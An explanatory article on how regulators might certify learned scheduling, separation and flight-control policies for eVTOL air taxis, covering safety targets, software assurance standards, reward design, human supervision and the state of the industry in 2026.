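# Certifying learned scheduling and flight-control policies for air taxis and vertiports

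## Air taxis, vertiports and the decisions a learned policy would make

An air taxi is a small aircraft that carries a few paying passengers over a short distance, within a city or between a city and its airport. Most air taxi companies are building electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, known as eVTOL aircraft. They fly between vertiports, which are sites with landing pads, parking stands and chargers. A vertiport in a dense district may have room for only one or two pads, and the aircraft have little energy to spare while they wait, so a person or an automated system has to decide quickly when each aircraft takes off and lands.

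Engineers have begun to train computer programs for that work and for neighbouring tasks. A learned policy is a function from observations to actions, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training and stay fixed in service. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to favour whatever earned more. The resulting policy may perform well and still be hard to approve, because an aviation authority wants evidence before passengers depend on equipment, and nobody can check a neural network line by line against a specification, as is expected under the standards for ordinary airborne software. The evidence that would suffice instead is disputed and depends a good deal on what the policy controls.

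The two main regulators define this class of aircraft differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies its rules for "VTOL-capable aircraft" to designs that use more than two lift units in vertical flight. EASA's *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) covers designs with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off mass of up to 5,700 kg. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies these aircraft as "powered-lift", which rise on engine thrust and depend mainly on fixed wings in cruise. The FAA's July 2025 guidance, *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, covers battery-electric designs with up to six passengers and a weight of up to 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg). A wingless aircraft with eight rotors therefore meets EASA's definition but not the FAA's.

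### One flight, from charger to pad

Before a trip of 15 nautical miles (28 km), the aircraft sits on a stand, plugged into a charger. Someone has to choose when to unplug it, because a fuller battery gives more margin in the air but keeps the next aircraft off the charger. Before departure, the operator checks that a pad is expected to be free at the destination and that the route has another place to land if none is.

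The aircraft then lifts off on its rotors. In its criteria for Joby Aviation's JAS4-1, the FAA (2024) describes an aircraft that works as a rotorcraft for take-off and landing and as an aeroplane in between. Many other designs work the same way. Once in forward flight, the aircraft joins a corridor, which *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines as an air route that links two vertiports within set horizontal and vertical limits. It shares the corridor with other aircraft, not all of which fly at the same speed.

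Arriving aircraft have to queue near the destination. *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) models this airspace as a funnel, with rings of holding slots that get lower and closer in towards the landing pad at the bottom. Unlike an airliner, an eVTOL aircraft can hover in a slot, but hovering drains its battery much faster than cruising on a wing. When the pad is free, the aircraft descends, lands and moves to a stand to recharge.

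### Three layers of decision

A learned policy could enter this flight at three levels, and they differ in almost everything that matters to a regulator.

| Layer | What the policy observes | What it commands | Time scale | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Expected arrivals, free pads and chargers, reported state of charge | Take-off and landing times, pads, chargers | Tens of seconds to minutes | Two aircraft converge on one pad, or one holds until its battery is nearly empty |
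| Separation | Own position and speed, positions and speeds of nearby traffic | Changes of speed, heading or altitude | Seconds | Mid-air collision |
| Flight control | Attitude, rotation rates, airspeed, rotor speeds | Attitude, thrust, control surfaces | Many times a second | Loss of control |

Researchers have already developed learned scheduling policies. A group at the University at Buffalo represents the spots in a vertiport's airspace as one graph and the vehicles as another. A graph neural network extracts features from both, and further layers use them to choose an action for each aircraft: keep hovering or cruising, stay idle or take off, or land on an allocated spot. The group evaluates the policy on delay, collisions and battery consumption in simulations of scaled-down multi-rotor vehicles.

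The standard for a separation policy is harder to meet and, at present, vaguer. Loss of separation means that two aircraft have come closer than the required minimum distance, but nobody has settled that minimum for air taxis. Until an authority sets it, a claim that a policy keeps aircraft apart has no agreed meaning. Vinogradov and colleagues screened 2,039 papers on corridors and separation and kept 62. Only about a quarter of those dealt with separation distances, and the research often used standards written for commercial and general aviation, whose distances may be too large for dense city traffic.

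The flight-control layer already relies heavily on software, though none of it is learned. In most eVTOL designs, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into rotor speeds and surface movements. EASA therefore treats the lift units as actuators of the flight control system, and gives a frozen motor-speed command as an example of a failure that could be as serious as losing a motor. This layer differs from scheduling in how little time people have to correct an error. A dispatcher may have minutes to change a bad landing sequence, while a pilot close to the ground may have a second or less to respond to a bad thrust command.

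### A two-pad vertiport

The arguments over certification are easier to judge with a small example. In this one, a vertiport with two pads, six stands and six chargers sits at the end of two corridors. Its operator requires at least 90 seconds between successive landings on the same pad. A learned arrival scheduler runs on a ground computer. Every ten seconds, it reads the reported position and state of charge of each inbound aircraft and the condition of both pads, then assigns each aircraft a pad and a landing time. Each aircraft also carries its own copy of a learned separation policy, which may change the aircraft's speed, heading or altitude once a second. Conventional software drives the rotors, and each aircraft has a pilot on board.

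Now suppose that an aircraft breaks down on one pad while six others are inbound. The scheduler moves all six to the remaining pad, and with gaps of 90 seconds the sixth lands seven and a half minutes after the first. The separation policies slow some aircraft and turn others to create those gaps. Each detour uses energy that the scheduler did not plan for, so the aircraft have less charge when it makes its next plan. The energy margin shrinks even though everything except the broken-down aircraft is working as designed.

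### Rewards are not limits

Training a scheduler for this vertiport starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts. The state *s* describes the situation: where the aircraft are, how much charge each has, which pads are free. The action *a* is the assignment of pads and times. The transition rule *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state, and it depends only on the present state and action, not on how the traffic came to be there. The reward *r* is a number that scores the step. A policy π is a rule for picking actions from states, and training searches for the π with the highest expected total

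E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones.

In practice the policy receives position reports that may be wrong and the battery computer's estimate of the state of charge, rather than the true state.

A simple reward for the arrival scheduler, built from the same concerns by which the Buffalo group judges its policy, might be

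*r* = −*D* − 20*S* − 5*B*.

Here *D* is the total delay, in minutes, that waiting aircraft build up during the step. *S* is the number of landings that break the 90-second spacing. *B* is the total number of percentage points by which the aircraft that land in the step fall below a 20 per cent state of charge, counted separately for each aircraft and then added. The weights are invented, but any designer has to choose some, and the consequences of that choice are easy to miss.

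Suppose an aircraft on final approach will touch down 80 seconds after the one before it, ten seconds too soon. The scheduler can let it land, with a penalty of 20 points, or send it round again. On a quiet morning, the second circuit adds six minutes of delay, a penalty of 6 points, so sending it round scores better. On a busy afternoon, the same circuit also delays five aircraft behind it by three minutes each. This raises the penalty to 21 points, so breaking the spacing rule scores better. (For simplicity, this leaves out γ and the battery term.) The result follows from the penalty the designer chose for a violation, not from a fault in training.

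Raising the weight has limited effect. At 1,000 points, a certain violation would rarely be worthwhile, but few violations are certain in advance. Wind shifts landing times, so a tighter schedule reduces delay but slightly raises the chance of a breach. At that weight, saving one minute justifies any added risk below one in a thousand. Lowering the tolerated risk to one in a billion would require a weight of a billion, and the policy would then have to learn from a huge penalty that almost never occurs in the simulator. The trained network also only approximates the best policy, and it may make errors in situations that were rare in training. Some methods train under a separate cap on violations, but the cap usually applies to an average over many runs, so a single landing can still exceed it.

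The planner of Mohapatra and colleagues, which involves no learning, instead minimises priority-weighted delay and treats spacing on the pad as a hard constraint. If one aircraft lands at time *t*₁, the next must land at *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + *s*, where *s* is the time on the pad plus a safety gap. A plan that breaks this inequality is inadmissible however much delay it would save. However, the constraint applies only to planned times, which the planner has to revise when wind disrupts them. A hard constraint can also leave no admissible plan in an emergency. If an aircraft with a failing battery can land only by cutting the spacing to 80 seconds, most people would want it to land. Replacing the constraint with a penalty would permit that landing, but would also permit cutting the spacing to reduce delay on a busy afternoon.

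### Failure conditions and the numerical target

A regulator starts by asking what would happen to the people on board if a function failed, and how likely that is, rather than how much reward a policy earns. A failure condition is the effect of a fault on the aircraft and its occupants. Engineers grade it as having no safety effect, or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Catastrophic generally means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

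EASA's special condition requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. Hazardous conditions must be "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". The standards body ASTM defines an extremely improbable event as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The special condition gives no numbers for these terms, but EASA's accepted methods for showing compliance define "extremely improbable" as at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for Category Enhanced. Every aircraft that carries commercial passengers or flies over a congested area must belong to that category.

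The safety target for air taxis varies by regulator, so the often-quoted figure of one in a billion does not apply to all of them. *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, compares the regulators' targets. For an aircraft carrying two to six passengers for hire, the FAA's draft policy sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times looser than EASA's, and ANAC also proposes 10⁻⁸. The FAA (2024) released its draft for comment in June of that year. The Air Current, a trade publication, later reported that the agency had postponed the final version to mid-2026, and no final text appears to have followed. The FAA's July 2025 certification guidance refers readers to this policy, so the American target is still provisional.

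All these figures come from the same short calculation. Take the rate of fatal accidents that society accepts, take the share that aircraft systems cause, and divide by the number of catastrophic failure conditions in the design. For large aeroplanes the customary inputs are one accident in a million hours, 10 per cent and 100 conditions:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once in ten million hours.

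ANAC keeps the 10 per cent and the 100 conditions but starts from one fatal accident in 100,000 hours, which gives 10⁻⁸. It rounded that rate up from Brazilian and American records for small aircraft flying for hire, which show two to five fatal accidents per million hours. The agency expects small aircraft to be near the high end of that range. Using the recorded range directly would give 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which lies between the European target and the other two.

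EASA defends the stricter figure by comparing air taxis with the ground transport they would replace. Tauszig's *Special Condition VTOL*, a paper from inside the agency, reports simulations of flights within a city. At 10⁻⁹, the simulations give 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, worse than a bus (0.23) and better than a car (2.7). At 10⁻⁸, they give 8.3, about three times as bad as a car. The simulations include only random system failures, whereas the figures for cars and buses include every cause, so the comparison makes the aircraft look relatively safer than they are. ANAC compares air taxis with the helicopters that already do similar work. Single-engine helicopters fly intensively over Brazilian and American cities with a safety record that ANAC finds acceptable, while European rules mostly keep them away from such places. EASA's comparison seems more relevant for a service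 that hopes to carry commuters in large numbers, but it rests on a judgement about what the public will accept, which engineering cannot settle.

Regulators also differ on what the aircraft must be able to do after a failure. EASA requires that a Category Enhanced aircraft be able to continue to its destination or a preselected diversion site after any failure or combination of failures that is not catastrophic. The FAA offers two tiers, "essential" performance and the more demanding "increased" performance. Its draft guidance reserved passenger service for the "increased" tier, but the final text dropped that restriction, according to Flying's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance*.

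Tauszig works through an example of how the 10⁻⁹ threshold affects a flight plan. An aircraft has eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. The probability of two failing together is on the order of 10⁻⁸, which is too high to ignore, so the aircraft must be able to cope with a double failure. The probability of three failing together is far below 10⁻⁹. After a double failure, the aircraft can still fly 4 nautical miles if the failure occurs in the first third of a 15-mile trip, 3 miles in the middle third, and 2 miles in the last. Every point on the route must therefore have a usable landing site within that range. Near the end of the trip, that site may be the destination itself. If the scheduler fills both pads at the two-pad vertiport, the aircraft could lose the landing site its flight plan relied on.

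Multiplying probabilities works here because the batteries fail independently. It would not work for the separation policies in the example, since every aircraft carries the same network with the same parameters, and two copies given similar inputs tend to make the same mistake.

Failure rates are also of little use for assessing design errors. Engineers can measure how fast a motor wears out, but a fault in a program is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. Authorities address such errors through assurance levels, which set how rigorous the development must be. On the usual scale, level A goes with catastrophic failure conditions, B with hazardous, C with major and D with minor ones. EASA follows this scale for Category Enhanced and requires level A where a failure could be catastrophic, while the FAA's draft would accept level B.

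The required level depends on the worst failure condition a component can cause, which depends on what surrounds it. If an aircraft's separation policy is the last thing preventing a collision, its failure is catastrophic. If a pilot or a second system can reliably catch its errors, the severity may drop, and the required level with it. The same network could therefore need very different evidence in two aircraft. The special condition governs equipment on the aircraft, so the one-in-a-billion target does not directly apply to the arrival scheduler, which runs on the ground, even though the scheduler's mistakes could put two aircraft over the same pad.

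Flight testing cannot confirm numbers this small. For powered-lift aircraft, the FAA expects to use at least 300 flight hours as its baseline for showing that systems function reliably. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysis, and neural networks are difficult to analyze.

### The industry in December 2026

No eVTOL air taxi has an FAA type certificate, the design approval required before ordinary commercial service. Aviation International News's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Uber's air taxi division expected to start service in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024. Manufacturers then moved their dates to 2025 and 2026, but nobody bought an air taxi ticket in 2026 either. At mid-year, Joby still had "a finite amount of work" to finish before it could begin the flight tests that count towards certification, according to a quote in Aviation Week's *Joby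 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year-End*.

Rules for operating air taxis and designing vertiports have advanced faster than certification of the aircraft. The FAA states on its public air taxi page, *Advanced Air Mobility*, that it has finished updating its regulations so that powered-lift aircraft can operate. In October 2026 it released a draft design standard for vertiports that drops earlier limits on aircraft weight and size (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Draft Vertiport Design Standards Remove Weight and Size Limits*). The same month, the Vermont manufacturer Beta Technologies received the first FAA market survey authorisation for an eVTOL aircraft, which is well short of a type certificate (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies*).

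Aircraft are nevertheless already flying real routes. The FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which a presidential order created in June 2025, pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators to fly useful missions before certification. The government chose eight projects in March 2026, and they now span 28 states. AIN counts flights in about a dozen of those states, carrying cargo that included medicines, disaster-response equipment and a genetically modified pig heart. Two of Beta's electric aeroplanes carried the heart from Virginia to Baltimore in July. These aeroplanes use a runway, so the programme's first missions did not involve eVTOL aircraft.

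Three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight under the programme, but only Elroy Air is using an eVTOL aircraft. Its hybrid-electric freighter made the programme's first uncrewed flights in Louisiana in late August. Joby and Reliable Robotics have used converted Cessna Caravans, which are conventional single-engine aeroplanes. Joby's Caravan crossed the United States with an operator watching from the ground, and the company reports that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs on the eastbound leg. Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan at Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot on board. Autonomous flight does not require a learned policy, because hand-written control laws can also fly an aircraft without pilot input.

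## The case for certifying only conventional software and keeping learned policies advisory

Two developers of pilotless aircraft have kept machine learning out of the functions that keep the aircraft safe. Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, is building a four-passenger eVTOL aircraft with no pilot on board and hopes to put it into service by 2030. According to Wisk's web page *You Have Questions, We Have Answers*, the aircraft "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning". In December 2025, the trade publication EV Design & Manufacturing similarly described Wisk's decision-making software as procedural and deterministic.

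Reliable Robotics, which is flying a Cessna Caravan with a remote pilot, made the same choice after asking what the FAA had the legal authority to approve. In The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, a podcast interview from early 2026, its chief executive, Robert Rose, says that in the company's first months engineers listed the problems an autonomous aircraft has to solve and possible solutions to each, then crossed out solutions as they learned the regulations. They ruled out neural networks that interpret camera or laser-scanner images because no standard explains how to show that a collection of training data complies with the rules. The company chose radar to detect traffic and adapted the FAA's airliner standards for landing in zero visibility. By December 2025 the FAA had agreed to the project's certification basis, plans and means of compliance, as Rose told Congress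 in *Statement of Robert W. Rose* (2025). Rose describes the remaining work as a long process of completing hundreds of submissions, none of which involves a research problem.

Pilots' organisations reach a similar conclusion out of concern for pilots' authority. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argue that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should see how the system selected each option and the confidence attached to it, choose one or none, and start any resulting action. The associations also want AI certified to the same standard as any other aircraft system. They consider a "black box", whose processing nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board or in air traffic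 control.

They also argue that if a pilot and a program share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for the result, and pilots may start choosing whatever protects them legally over whatever is safest. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* addresses the same worry differently. The agency treats AI as a tool that cannot be accountable, so responsibility moves to the designer as automation takes over work from the crew. This approach assigns responsibility without requiring a pilot to approve each action.

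The pilots and the developers both support this position, but they disagree about whether an aircraft needs a pilot. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as irreplaceable. Wisk plans to operate without one, using a supervisor on the ground who can send an aircraft to another landing site or order it to land at once, but cannot fly it. That design would fail the pilots' test even though it contains no learned component. The two groups agree on a narrower claim about software, which is that any safety-critical function should run on code that engineers can trace to its requirements, and a learned policy should only make suggestions that a person or a conventional program can reject.

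### From a hazard to a line of code

The claim rests on a chain of evidence that aviation already uses and regulators already accept. Three industry standards define this chain: ARP4761A for safety assessment, ARP4754B for the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C for software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the current versions of the two ARP documents in December 2023, and DO-178C dates from 2011. A conventional separation function, written by hand for the aircraft that serve the two-pad vertiport, shows how the chain works.

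Work starts with a functional hazard assessment under ARP4761A. Engineers list how the function could fail: it gives no command when two aircraft are converging, commands a turn in the wrong direction, or commands an unnecessary turn. They then grade the severity of each failure's effect. A turn towards other traffic is catastrophic if nothing else would prevent the collision. Next, engineers draw fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to a given event. They use these to divide the permitted probability of the event among the parts of the system. They also look for common causes of failure, such as a flaw in a program that two supposedly independent computers both run.

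ARP4754B turns these results into requirements. Aircraft requirements lead to system requirements, which lead to requirements for each item of hardware or software. At every level, engineers validate the requirements by showing that they are correct and complete, and later verify that the product meets them. For example, the software might be required to command a lower speed within one second if the gap to the aircraft ahead is below the limit and closing. The hazard assessment also sets the assurance level, from A to D, that the software must reach.

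Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. They record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code comes from. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs. The standard sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

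Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each part of a decision can change the outcome on its own. The decision in the speed requirement has two parts, "below the limit" and "closing", so three tests suffice: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. Unexercised code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or, most importantly, behaviour that the designers never intended.

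### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a learned separation policy replaces the hand-written function. The policy is a small neural network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, five possible commands, and 5,829 parameters in total.

Hazard assessment stays almost the same for learned components. A turn towards other traffic is equally dangerous whatever produced it, and the FAA expects to use the existing method to set these components' assurance levels. It is harder to list the ways the component itself could go wrong. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part can fail and trace the consequences, but the FAA warns that a neural network's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable.

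The system requirements also still apply, since the designer can demand a minimum gap between aircraft. But the designer cannot derive lower-level requirements that describe the network's inner workings, or show that they cover the system requirement. Training set the value of each parameter, and nothing in the specification determines why one is 0.37 rather than 0.41. The designer could declare the parameters themselves to be the low-level requirements, and the code would then trace to them perfectly, but there would still be no evidence connecting the parameters to the minimum-gap requirement.

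Structural coverage gives false assurance about the network. The code that runs it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. One or two ordinary inputs will execute every statement and take every branch both ways, so the software would easily pass even the level A criterion. But the 128 hidden units can be on or off in up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network may respond differently in each. Full coverage of the loop does not rule out a response that turns the aircraft towards another.

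Some conventional evidence still applies to learned policies. Engineers can show that the flight computer reproduces the trained network's calculations accurately, on time and within its memory. The FAA therefore separates the model, a mathematical function that needs new methods, from its implementation, which it regards as entirely traditional. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee is drafting a machine-learning standard known as ED-324, also see the gap in existing methods as one that concerns the model. They describe existing practice as design done "by humans for humans", with source code that traces to functional requirements.

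The case for certifying only conventional software depends on traceability rather than determinism, although Wisk and Rose both use the word "deterministic." A network with fixed parameters is also deterministic, but a learned separation policy of this kind would fail a test of traceability. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in the operating environment. Designers can assess a learned system before release and reassess it with each update. They cannot qualify every version of a learning system, so they would have to assure the learning itself, a problem to which the FAA gives lower priority.

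The boundary between conventional and learned software is also less clear than a ban on machine learning suggests. ACAS X, the FAA's newer family of collision avoidance systems, replaced rules designed around particular scenarios with weighted risk models that the FAA says came from machine learning. Its developers computed the logic in advance, by optimising over a Markov decision process, and the aircraft looks up the result. No engineer wrote that logic line by line, but experts can inspect it entry by entry, and an industry committee has standardised it. Jon Hanlon of the drone delivery company Zipline takes a similar middle position in an article from the business aviation association NBAA, arguing that static code that draws on machine learning can fly an aircraft at least as safely as a person. Rose, who says in the same article that "we don't use AI on the airplane", wants the FAA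 to finish ACAS X, and Reliable Robotics works to detect-and-avoid standards that use ACAS X algorithms.

American policy can be read both ways. The FAA wants applicants to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects and to move up as experience accumulates, so it treats advisory use as an early stage. In 2024 it planned to publish its first settled policy paper on specific uses in early 2026, gave no date for a formal advisory circular, and thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. The agency accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that the assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still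 describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence, though the project behind it ended in September 2024.

### Aircraft certificate or ground service

The chain applies in full to an onboard policy. A separation or flight-control policy is part of the aircraft's design, so the manufacturer has to show compliance under the type certificate. A company that adds the policy to an existing aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, the route Reliable Robotics has taken with the Caravan.

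The arrival scheduler runs on a ground computer and falls under other rules. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2023/1768 sorts air traffic equipment by what it does. EASA must certify equipment that supports air traffic control by enabling separation or preventing collisions. An approved design organisation declares compliance for much communication, navigation and surveillance equipment, and a statement of compliance is enough for most of the rest. A scheduler would probably need a certificate if controllers use its landing times to keep aircraft apart. One that only books pads, and leaves separation to others, might need a statement or fall outside the regulation.

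Ground software also has assurance levels, defined in DO-278A (published in Europe as ED-109A). This counterpart to DO-178C has six levels, the highest roughly equivalent to DO-178C's level A. It relies on much the same tracing and testing, so moving a neural network from the aircraft to the ground does not fix the gaps in its traceability, though it can change how much evidence is required.

American rules have a larger gap. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 146 of its regulations, under which it would certify companies that supply automated data services, such as software that compares flight plans and resolves conflicts before take-off. The proposal accompanied a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight and was designed for those drones, which carry no passengers and weigh at most 1,320 pounds (599 kg). As proposed, it does not cover air taxis with people on board.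 A vertiport operator who installs a private arrival scheduler for air taxis therefore has no obvious approval to apply for, unless air traffic controllers rely on the scheduler's output.

These differences give a company that cannot certify a learned function on its aircraft an incentive to move the function to the ground, where the requirements are lighter or undefined. The conventional view does not address this incentive. The aircraft would then run only traceable software, but a neural network on the ground would choose when it flies to a pad.

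### Scheduling without learning

For arrival scheduling there is a well-understood alternative. Mixed-integer programming describes a problem with quantities that can take any value, such as landing times, and choices that are yes or no, such as which pad to use and which aircraft goes first. For the two-pad vertiport, let *e*ᵢ be the earliest time, in seconds, at which aircraft *i* can land, *l*ᵢ the latest time its battery allows, *w*ᵢ its priority, and *t*ᵢ the time the scheduler chooses. The program minimises the weighted delay

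Σ *w*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)

subject to *e*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ ≤ *l*ᵢ for every aircraft and, whenever *i* lands before *j* on the same pad,

*t*ⱼ ≥ *t*ᵢ + 90.

A solver first lets the yes-or-no choices take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a minimum delay that no real schedule can beat. It then fixes the choices one at a time and abandons any branch whose best possible delay is worse than that of a schedule it has already found. If it runs to the end, it proves that its schedule is the best one, and if it is stopped early, it can still report how far from the best its schedule might be. A neural network on its own doesn't provide these guarantees.

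Scheduling becomes much harder as aircraft are added. Six aircraft on two pads allow 5,040 combinations of pad and landing order, and a computer could try them all. Twelve aircraft allow more than six billion. Solvers skip most of these, but their running time is hard to predict, and a city with many vertiports, departures and chargers is a far larger problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says the industry generally wants machine learning because it can take on problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as predicting optimal flight paths.

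A solver is not a traceable program in the DO-178C sense either. Commercial solvers are large and intricate, and their makers did not develop them to aviation standards, so anyone who relies on one for safety needs some other reason to believe its answers. A schedule is much easier to check than to find. A short program can check a schedule for six aircraft with at most 17 comparisons, two for each aircraft's landing window and up to five for the gaps between aircraft on a pad. Engineers could write that checker to DO-278A, trace every line, and apply it to any schedule, whether a solver or a neural network proposed it.

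EASA has given this arrangement some support. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". EASA said that if an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. The paper describes an approach, not a binding rule, and concerns tools that approved organisations use. It is not yet settled whether a scheduler that issues live landing times counts as a tool or as an operational system.

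Fully checking a schedule is also difficult. The checker can compare the schedule with the positions and states of charge that aircraft report, but it cannot verify those reports. It also cannot detect when a schedule that satisfies every inequality now will leave no safe option in five minutes. When it rejects a schedule, a fallback has to supply another. The simplest fallback lands aircraft in order of arrival. This is easy to certify but may be slow, and it can itself make an aircraft miss its latest landing time.

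V-HATT, a toolbox for running a vertiport, keeps a human supervisor in charge while automation helps manage the traffic. Its developers tested it on a New York heliport, which is more realistic than an invented vertiport, although fuel-burning helicopters can wait longer than electric air taxis.

### Can a person check the advice in time?

On an ordinary day, a supervisor at the two-pad vertiport probably has ample time to check each proposed pad and landing time against the aircraft's battery charge. With 90 seconds between landings on each pad, the pads could take 80 aircraft an hour, or one every 45 seconds, but the six stands can't handle that many. If each aircraft needs 20 minutes to unload, charge and load, the stands can handle only 18 an hour, which leaves the supervisor 200 seconds for each landing.

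When a pad closes, the scheduler moves six aircraft at once and issues a new plan every ten seconds. If the supervisor needs five seconds to check each aircraft, a full check takes 30 seconds, and by then three newer plans have arrived. The operator could show the supervisor a new plan only when it is clearly better than the old one. This would give the supervisor more time but lose some of the efficiency that made the operator want a learned scheduler.

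The supervisor's attention is a tighter limit than speed. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and that the supervisor catches 99 per cent of those. The scheduler issues 3,600 plans in a ten-hour day, so the supervisor would accept an unsafe one about every 28 days. A 99 per cent catch rate is a generous assumption for someone who has just seen 999 safe plans in a row. ECA and IFALPA themselves warn that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. EASA says, as part of its human-centred approach, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that authorities should ask whether the expected role is realistic when operations are abnormal.

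At the separation layer, a learned policy may issue a command every second, too often for a person to check each one. The pilot can only follow the commands or ignore them. Airliners already work this way. When the collision avoidance system issues a command to climb or descend, crews are trained to obey at once, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. This output is called an advisory, but safety depends on its being right. A learned separation policy labeled advisory would therefore need the same assurance as one that controls the aircraft directly.

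There is still little direct evidence on supervision. In July 2026 Wisk and NASA finished a simulation in which one person on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft on instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California (Ryan, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, 2026). The supervisors talked to air traffic controllers through routine flights and contingencies, while researchers measured response times, task delays, situational awareness and workload. Ryan reports no results. Even good results would apply to supervising conventional software that handles most events alone, which is a different job from judging a stream of proposals.

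The advisory arrangement suits scheduling best, mostly because a program can check the plans. It also sacrifices less performance there than critics might fear. If learned schedulers turn out to be faster, an operator can let one propose plans and let the checker accept or reject them, which keeps most of the speed. At a single small vertiport, a conventional solver may be fast enough anyway. Going without a learned scheduler would matter more across a city, where a slow or cautious scheduler keeps more aircraft waiting in the air. Waiting drains their batteries, so refusing a better scheduler would hurt safety as well as business.

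### Conventional software without a pilot

One pilotless passenger aircraft already has a type certificate. The Civil Aviation Administration of China issued it in October 2023 for the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat multicopter, and issued the first operating certificates for the aircraft in March 2025. Passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a route that staff set before departure, and people in a ground control centre supervise it.

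The EH216-S approval shows that a major regulator will accept an aircraft without a pilot, but it is much weaker evidence about software. EHang's public descriptions give no sign that a learned policy controls the aircraft. However, neither the company nor the authority has published the verification evidence needed to confirm this, so other regulators cannot tell how closely the work followed DO-178C. Developers of conventional software can cite the EH216-S as a precedent for autonomy, but it hardly demonstrates their method.

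A company that chooses conventional software may still not carry out the method for certifying it. Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, sued the company and Boeing in June 2026, according to AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026). O'Neill alleges that the team behind the aircraft's vehicle management system, which controls flight and navigation, had done no unit testing (tests of individual pieces of code). By January 2025, the complaint states, the system had about 1,200 known defects, compared with 12 to 15 in the ground control software her own team had written. She also alleges that managers cut testing to protect a first-flight date and fired her 12 days after she filed a formal safety report. Wisk declined to comment, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

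Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after MCAS, a conventional flight-control function that relied on a single sensor, pushed them into dives. Even when every line of such a program traces to a requirement, the requirement can be wrong. Compliance with DO-178C shows that software does what its specification says, but whether the specification is safe depends on the hazard assessment and the people under pressure to finish it.

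Still, O'Neill could name the steps Wisk had allegedly skipped, because DO-178C lists them. An engineer with the same worry about a learned policy would have no accepted list to hold the company to.

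## The case for certifying the learning process

Regulators and engineers in Europe are now trying to list the evidence needed to certify a learned component. EASA and the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE accept that nobody can trace a network's parameters to a requirement, so they look for evidence in how the network acquired those parameters. In their view, a regulator can rely on a learned component if the training data were correct and represented the conditions of service, the training followed a controlled plan, and the finished model performs well on cases that were not in its training data. EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance". EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities in September that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

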